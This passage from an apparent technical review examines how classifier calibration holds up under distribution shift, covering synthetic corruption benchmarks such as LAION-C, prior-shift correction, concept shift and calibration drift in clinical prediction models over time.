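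For the two subtype tasks, Su and colleagues' results suggest a reason. They measured how far each image's internal features lay from the nearest class average in the training data. In random pairs of one new-subtype image and one familiar-subtype image, the new one had the larger distance only 45% to 47% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Training on only broad labels does little to separate subtypes in a network's features, so a new subtype's features can resemble those of familiar ones. Density-aware calibration relies on the same basic kind of signal, though its distances may hold more information. Su and colleagues' figure rose to 75% after pretraining on ImageNet, so density-aware calibration might do better with pretrained networks.

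#### Training methods and pretrained models

When models were trained from scratch without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. The combination halved the ECE of ordinary training on Living17 and Entity30, and neither technique was as consistent alone. After post-hoc calibration, no special training method was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy, so there is little reason to retrain a model that can be recalibrated.

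Starting from a large pretrained model helped whichever correction was used, both on clean data and under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues compared a vision transformer trained from scratch with one of the same size that started from DINOv2, and concluded that the gain came from pretraining rather than size.

#### Ensembles need a different recipe

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than the individual networks, whichever correction was used. This agrees with the results of Ovadia and colleagues on synthetically altered photographs, and is the clearest case of a finding that also held for natural shifts.

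Temperature scaling each network before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than scaling after averaging, though scaling after averaging was better on clean data in five of the eight tasks. A likely reason is that ensembles tend to be underconfident on clean images, which offsets part of the effect of a shift, and a temperature fitted after averaging removes that underconfidence.

The textures helped single models but often made ensembles less well calibrated, both under shift and on clean data. Textures and averaging both lower confidence, and together they probably lower it too much. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging, preferably with members that started from pretrained models.

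They did not run the same 420 models on synthetic corruptions, so the contrast with earlier rankings is between different studies and networks. But they used eight tasks, so it is unlikely that energy-based calibration lost its advantage because of a single dataset.

### When a model has already seen the damage

Corruption tests are meant to show how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. Heavy noise and blur were largely unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet, but many current models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including grainy, blurred and badly compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

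A web-trained model with a low ECE on blurred photographs may have learned how reliable its answers are on such images specifically. Testing it on them would then be closer to testing on clean data than to testing under unexpected drift.

The best evidence on how much familiarity with similar images matters concerns accuracy on sketches, not blurred images, and comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched the training set LAION-400M and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in a standard test set. They removed 8.3 million training images that resembled the test sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet did, then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone,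 with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so close copies explain little of CLIP's advantage over such networks.

But the remaining web images still included millions of other drawings, so a model that had never seen a particular sketch of a dog may have seen many sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand and used them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions such as drawings and paintings. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated web collection, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP only on natural images, 57 million of them, it did noticeably worse on renditions, because much of CLIP's apparent ability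 to handle a new style had come from training on that style.

Blur and noise may work the same way, but none of these researchers retrained a model on web images with the blurred and noisy ones removed, and none measured calibration. A test can still be useful when the model has seen similar corruptions in training. If an operator's cameras will go out of focus, a model that has learned from blurred images is better prepared. But its good results on blur don't show that its confidence will also fall when inputs change in a way it hasn't seen.

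### LAION-C: distortions the web doesn't contain

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to restore the element of surprise. It has six new distortions, chosen to be rare even in web collections. To check that the distorted pictures remain recognisable in principle, they trained a large vision transformer further on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions:

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after this training |
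|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | bent line segments replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | squares become alternately lighter and darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | overlapping circles, stars and squares cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
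| Stickers | patches from other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The large gains from retraining show that the distorted inputs still contain a good deal of usable information. But the retrained model may have learned tricks specific to each distortion, so the gains are not evidence that we should expect an ordinary model to use that information.

The benchmark groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broader ones, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs in each broad class. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues adjusted the levels so that accuracy falls gradually from nearly perfect to chance (6.25% with 16 classes). At the highest level, either people or a standard vision transformer should be guessing. These levels resemble the accuracy-matched scales described earlier, except that people can also serve as the reference.

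Nineteen students provided the human results in 11,400 laboratory trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The best of the 58 models clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. The two were about equal on the other three distortions, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines.

The new distortions also separated models better. Across nine models pretrained on web images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common tests of this kind. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even at the higher severity levels.

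#### How unfamiliar the distortions are

To measure the distance from web images, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance. A neural network, in this case CLIP, turns every image into a list of features. The calculation then compares the average (μ) and the spread (Σ) of the features in two collections:

distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two collections with the same average and spread have a distance of 0. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

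This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but the number reflects both how novel the corruptions are and how strong they are. Very heavy blur would move the features a long way even if the model had seen plenty of mild blur. Li and colleagues did not first match the two benchmarks for difficulty, and LAION-C is much harder, so part of the difference may come from stronger corruption.

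#### Using it for calibration

LAION-C reports accuracy but doesn't show whether confidence falls with it. To measure confidence too, a researcher would have to change how the scores are combined. Li and colleagues average the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad class, which stops broad classes with many members, such as dogs, from having an advantage. These averages don't add up to one, so they can't serve as confidence. The researcher would instead have to sum the probabilities within each broad class, then scale the 16 totals so that they add up to one.

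Stickers and mosaics pose another problem because they contain pieces of other pictures. If a model confidently names something on a sticker, the mistake is understandable, but it would still make the model look more overconfident.

The greater difficulty is that Li and colleagues' benchmark resembles ordinary drift less than ImageNet-C does. One of its distortions turns a photograph into a mosaic of other photographs, which an ageing lens would not do. The benchmark is meant to test how models respond to unfamiliar distortions, and Li and colleagues accept that these may have to be highly artificial. A model that stayed calibrated on both benchmarks would be more reassuring than one that stayed calibrated on only one.

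### What synthetic tests can establish

Real shifts usually mix several causes. In Roschewitz and colleagues' chest X-ray task, the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all change together. If ECE rises, we can't tell which change was responsible, and we can't weaken the shift to find where the problem began. A synthetic test changes one thing by a known amount and keeps the same photographs and labels. Su and colleagues used this approach on their own test images, so the clean and corrupted sets differed only in image quality.

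The satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues illustrates what this control can show. On the two datasets where all 16 encoders received the same ordinary colour images, the satellite-trained group still had higher ECE under cloud (0.44 against 0.25 at level 3). The scenes and simulated clouds were identical, so the difference must come from the encoders. Lehmann and colleagues describe such tests as a near shift, in which the scenes and sensors stay the same but conditions get worse. A different sensor or region is a far shift, and their cloud results can't be assumed to hold there.

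A failure on a synthetic test is more informative than a success. If a model's confidence stays at 95% while synthetic blur reduces its accuracy to 40%, the model is likely to be overconfident on real blur too. Laugros and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur. But good calibration under blur doesn't show that a model will stay calibrated on images from a new hospital or of an unfamiliar species.

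Synthetic tests can also show how strong a given perturbation must be before a model's calibration starts to fail, and whether a proposed fix works against that perturbation. But they are a poor basis for choosing between recalibration methods for a real deployment, as the results for energy-based and density-aware calibration show. Even a small labelled sample from a second scanner or site is more useful for that choice than another set of corruptions.

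## Deployment changes that input perturbation leaves out

Image corruptions and photographs from a second site change how a model's inputs look. Calibration can also fail when every input looks normal, because some classes have become rarer or because the same input now has a different correct label. In deployment, such changes can overlap for years, and the labels that would reveal them may arrive months late.

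### When class frequencies change

Suppose researchers train a model on scans, half of which show a disease, and it is perfectly calibrated on such data. A clinic then uses it on patients, only 10% of whom have the disease. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), this mismatch comes more often from the training data than from a change in the disease, because researchers include extra examples of a rare class to balance the dataset.

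Diseased scans look the same in both settings, and so do healthy ones, so Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for the clinic. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds for this scan = (share diseased / share healthy) × (frequency of such scans among the diseased / frequency among the healthy)

Only the first factor differs between the two settings. For a scan to which the model gives a probability of 0.80:

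1. The model's odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4.
2. Half of the training scans were positive, so the first factor was 1 and the second must be 4.
3. In the clinic, the first factor is 0.10/0.90 = 1/9.
4. The new odds are 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 0.31.

No pixel has changed, but the right answer has gone from "diseased" with a confidence of 0.80 to "healthy" with a confidence of 0.69. With more than two classes, the same rule is

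corrected pₖ = pₖ·(qₖ/πₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ·(qⱼ/πⱼ)

where πₖ is the frequency of class k in training and qₖ its frequency in use. As *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out, the rule is exact only with the true probabilities and frequencies, and in practice nobody knows either.

Errors in the original probabilities carry over to the corrected ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that these errors stay the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink in probability. If the model gives 0.98 where 0.90 would be right, it is off by eight percentage points. After the correction for the clinic, the two figures become 0.84 and 0.50, so the error grows to 34 points.

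#### A failure that ECE can miss

Suppose the model gives every scan a probability of disease of either 0.8 or 0.2. Of 100 patients in the clinic, 10 have the disease. The model gives 0.8 to 8 of them and to 18 of the 90 healthy patients. Its predictions of disease are therefore right 31% of the time, and its predictions of no disease 97% of the time. Its confidence in the predicted class is 0.80 on every scan and its overall accuracy is still 80%, so ECE is zero, but the class-wise calibration error is 0.26.

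Temperature scaling can't repair this, because it moves 0.80 and 0.20 in opposite directions, while the correction must lower them to 0.31 and 0.03. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) raised the imbalance between classes in steps from 1 to 10 across 30 medical image tasks. Calibration error grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling alone failed, but affine scaling, which can also add a constant to each class's logit, worked when the fit weighted the classes by their expected frequencies.

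#### Estimating the new frequencies

A clinic that doesn't know its disease rate can estimate it from the model's outputs. The usual procedure, expectation–maximisation (EM), starts from the training frequencies, corrects every prediction, takes the average corrected probability as the new estimate and repeats. In the example, the estimates start at 0.50, fall to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.22, and eventually settle at 0.10.

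This works because the model was already calibrated. If it gave the same scans 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate would settle at 0.20. With 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate would fall to zero, and the correction would rule out disease for everyone. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) therefore requires calibration before estimation. In a simulation, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that EM became less accurate as calibration worsened, most of all for underconfident models, but still came far closer to the true frequencies than making no correction.

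### When the same input gets a new label

No blur or rotation can imitate concept shift, because the input stays the same and only its correct label changes.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from research paper titles. The phrase "neural network attack" was first popular in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. A model that assigned such titles to security with a confidence of 0.8 might be right 80% of the time at first and 30% of the time ten years later. Recalibration methods that look for unusual inputs would not flag these titles.

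Medical labels depend on how staff look for a condition. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a review of 27 studies of delirium prediction models. Hospitals used many different methods to check for delirium, some once a day and others more often, and the recorded rate varied widely. A hospital that moved from one daily check to three would probably record more delirium in identical patients, and a model calibrated under the old routine would then underestimate the risk.

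*McNdroid* (2026), a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for testing malware detectors, includes apps whose labels changed after the first annotation. In earlier years, a detector's uncertainty differed between these apps and the rest, but by 2023–2025 the difference had nearly disappeared. Uncertainty would therefore have been little help in finding the recent apps with unstable labels. (A revised label may only correct an early mistake, but it has the same effect on a calibration estimate that used the old one.)

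### Calibration over calendar time

Much of the evidence on calibration over several years comes from hospitals. Their models usually predict a patient's risk of an event, and researchers compare the average predicted risk with how often the event happens. They measure ranking separately with the AUC, the probability that a patient who has the event was given a higher risk than one who doesn't.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict kidney injury beginning during a hospital stay. They tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models overpredicted the risk. The injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same years, and Davis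 and colleagues found a strong link between that fall and the growing overprediction.

The fall in the rate can't fully explain the overprediction. By Bayes' rule, it would lower a 20% risk to 16.5%, and every model that started out calibrated would need the same correction in log-odds. But the overprediction kept growing for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues link this difference to changes in how strongly individual predictors were related to injury.

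Regression is not always the weaker choice. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, using models built on 2006 admissions. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that in this comparison, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest.

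Overpredicting a rare event is also a different fault from the overconfidence in the image tests. If a model estimates a 20% risk of injury for patients whose true risk is 10%, it predicts "no injury" with a confidence of 0.80 but is right 90% of the time, so in that sense it is underconfident. An operator who had learned from corrupted images to expect overconfidence would lower the model's confidence when it should be raised.

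The gap between predicted and actual risk can become large. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older, which raised the prediction, and better care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on them. Correcting only for class frequency would not be enough here, because the patients within each class had also changed.

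#### Newer studies

In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a large US health survey from 2016 to predict the loss of six or more teeth, then tested it every two years through 2024. The AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, while ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.035. For every 100 cases the model predicted in 2024, 79 occurred. The Brier score still improved, from 0.094 to 0.090. Tooth loss had become less common, which makes the outcome easier to predict and can hide a loss of calibration.

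Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks have the right spread and below 1 when they are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, with no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 83%, and a predicted 10% to about 17%.

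| System | Slope before release | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward | AUC, same three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient getting worse | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before ranking does. That fits systems A and B well, but in system D the AUC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first months, when the change in slope was still within its margin of error.

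Loss of calibration was more closely associated with the share of missing inputs than with patient demographics or the event rate. But system A's event rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, too narrow a range to affect calibration much. Davis and colleagues studied a different kind of change, so the two findings may not conflict.

Some forms of this drift are easier to fix than others. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, all predicted risks are shifted by the same amount in log-odds, so adding one constant corrects them. Structural drift changes how much each predictor matters and requires a new model. In the Polish records, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods, but a fitted model showed only level drift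 because the changes partly cancelled out. Adding a constant alone would not correct the falling slopes in Kopanitsa's systems.

Drift doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found calibration shifts in models for sepsis and delirium at several hospitals, but found no loss of clinical usefulness in the resulting decisions.

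Outside medicine, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* tested a loan-default model on each year from 2010 to 2018, after training it on earlier loans. Average ECE was 0.035 without updates and 0.026 when isotonic regression was refitted every year. But yearly recalibration made the model's performance less steady, raising the average year-to-year change in AUC and ECE combined from 0.032 to 0.042. A correction fitted to the previous year's loans can overfit that year's peculiarities. The difference in steadiness could be due to chance, since it comes from nine yearly results on one dataset.

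### Benchmarks ordered by date

*Wild-Time* turns this kind of follow-up into a public benchmark. Yao and colleagues collected five timestamped datasets that provide six tasks. They train a model on the earlier years and compare its results on held-out data from those years with its results on data from later years.

| Task | Years covered | Score, training years | Score, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
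| Gender from school yearbook photographs | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

None of the 13 training methods that Yao and colleagues compared was consistently better than ordinary training. Their main measures are accuracy and AUC, so the benchmark doesn't report calibration. To add calibration, a researcher would only have to save each prediction's confidence and compute the signed gap and ECE for every year.

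Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually, and left sudden shifts to other benchmarks. Their results therefore can't show how often models get worse with age. The hospital records also give dates only in three-year blocks, to protect patients' privacy, which hides any faster changes.

A single split between past and future also cannot show whether a model did badly in a given year because the year was unusual or because it was far from the training data. *Drift Happens* (2026) separates the two with a matrix in which each row is a training cut-off and each column is a test period. If even models trained up to the year before do badly, the year was probably unusual, whereas if only older models do badly, their age is the more likely cause. The same matrix filled with ECE values would show how long a model stays calibrated without an update.

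### Real drift does not climb a ladder

Recorded drift is less regular than the steps of a graded benchmark.

A decline in accuracy can reverse even when the inputs drift smoothly. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) describes the yearbook photographs as drifting smoothly with fashion and photographic style, but Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986.

Deployment conditions can also change suddenly. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) tested one model on patients from successive waves of COVID-19. The model's calibration index, where lower is better, was 0.02 in the first wave, 0.08 with the Delta variant and 0.12 with Omicron. The interval for Omicron runs from 0.04 to 0.47, so calibration may have worsened slightly or severely. A sudden change leaves little time to collect the data needed to measure its effect.

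Yearly averages can hide seasonal calibration errors. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients in summer and 10% in winter. A scan that indicates a 30% risk in summer would indicate a 47% risk in winter. A model fitted to the whole year would overestimate risk in summer and underestimate it in winter, and the two errors would offset each other in a yearly average. Most of the long studies described here use periods of a year or longer, and Kopanitsa's monthly records cover at most two years.

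Several kinds of shift often occur at once. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes change over time in tabular data as a combination of covariate shift, changing class frequencies and concept shift. The effects of these shifts on calibration can add up or cancel, so testing each one separately doesn't show their combined effect.

#### Building a benchmark from a drift record

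An operator with a few years of logs could use them to design a more realistic graded test:

1. Choose the perturbation types from the quantities that moved, such as image sharpness, missing inputs or class frequencies.
2. Set the severity levels at values that occurred. If 2% of laboratory results were missing in 15 of 24 months, 8% in six and 20% in three, the levels are 2%, 8% and 20%.
3. Weight each level by its share of the predictions. With equally busy months, the weights here are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.
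4. Keep together the changes that occurred together, for example by rebuilding a whole bad month with its missing inputs and its disease rate.

Simulated missing data has to follow the recorded pattern of gaps closely. In Kopanitsa's acute-care systems, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. Deleting values at random would not reproduce any link between a missing result and the patient's condition.

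An experimenter can imitate a change in class frequencies by resampling the test set. Concept shift takes more work to imitate because experts have to relabel old examples under the new rules. Logs cover only the past, so a record that ended in 2019 would not include the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Delayed and missing labels

All the studies above measured calibration after the outcomes were known, but an operator usually has to decide before then. In Kopanitsa's systems, labels took one to three days for transfers to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. For loans, they can take years. The loan study recalibrated each year using the outcomes of the previous year's loans, but a loan issued in December may default much later, so a real lender would have had to use older data.

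Rare events add to the delay. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a check needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. At an injury rate of 6.2%, 100 cases require about 1,600 patients. A hospital that admits 200 patients a month would need eight months to collect that data, and the drift may have changed by then.

Some labels are missing because of earlier decisions. The loan data include only loans that lenders granted, so nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts, as Van Calster and colleagues explain. If 30 of 100 high-risk patients would have become ill without early treatment, and treatment prevents ten of those cases, a correct prediction of 30% untreated risk will look ten points too high. Recalibrating the model to the observed 20% could then lead doctors to treat fewer patients.

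Unlabelled data can't fully replace the missing labels. If two hospitals have identical scans but one has changed its definition of the disease, any estimate that uses only the scans and the model's outputs must be the same for both, although the model is calibrated in at most one of them. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating performance without labels, but states that no such method can work in general without assumptions about how confidence relates to correctness after the shift. It recommends labelling a small sample from the new conditions when the shift is severe. It also recommends manual review when estimated performance drops below the acceptable level or the estimated class frequencies move far from those in the validation data.

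Operational records can give earlier warning of some problems. Kopanitsa found that missing and late inputs increased before or as calibration worsened, and an operator can count these on the day they occur. Such counts would not reveal a changed definition.
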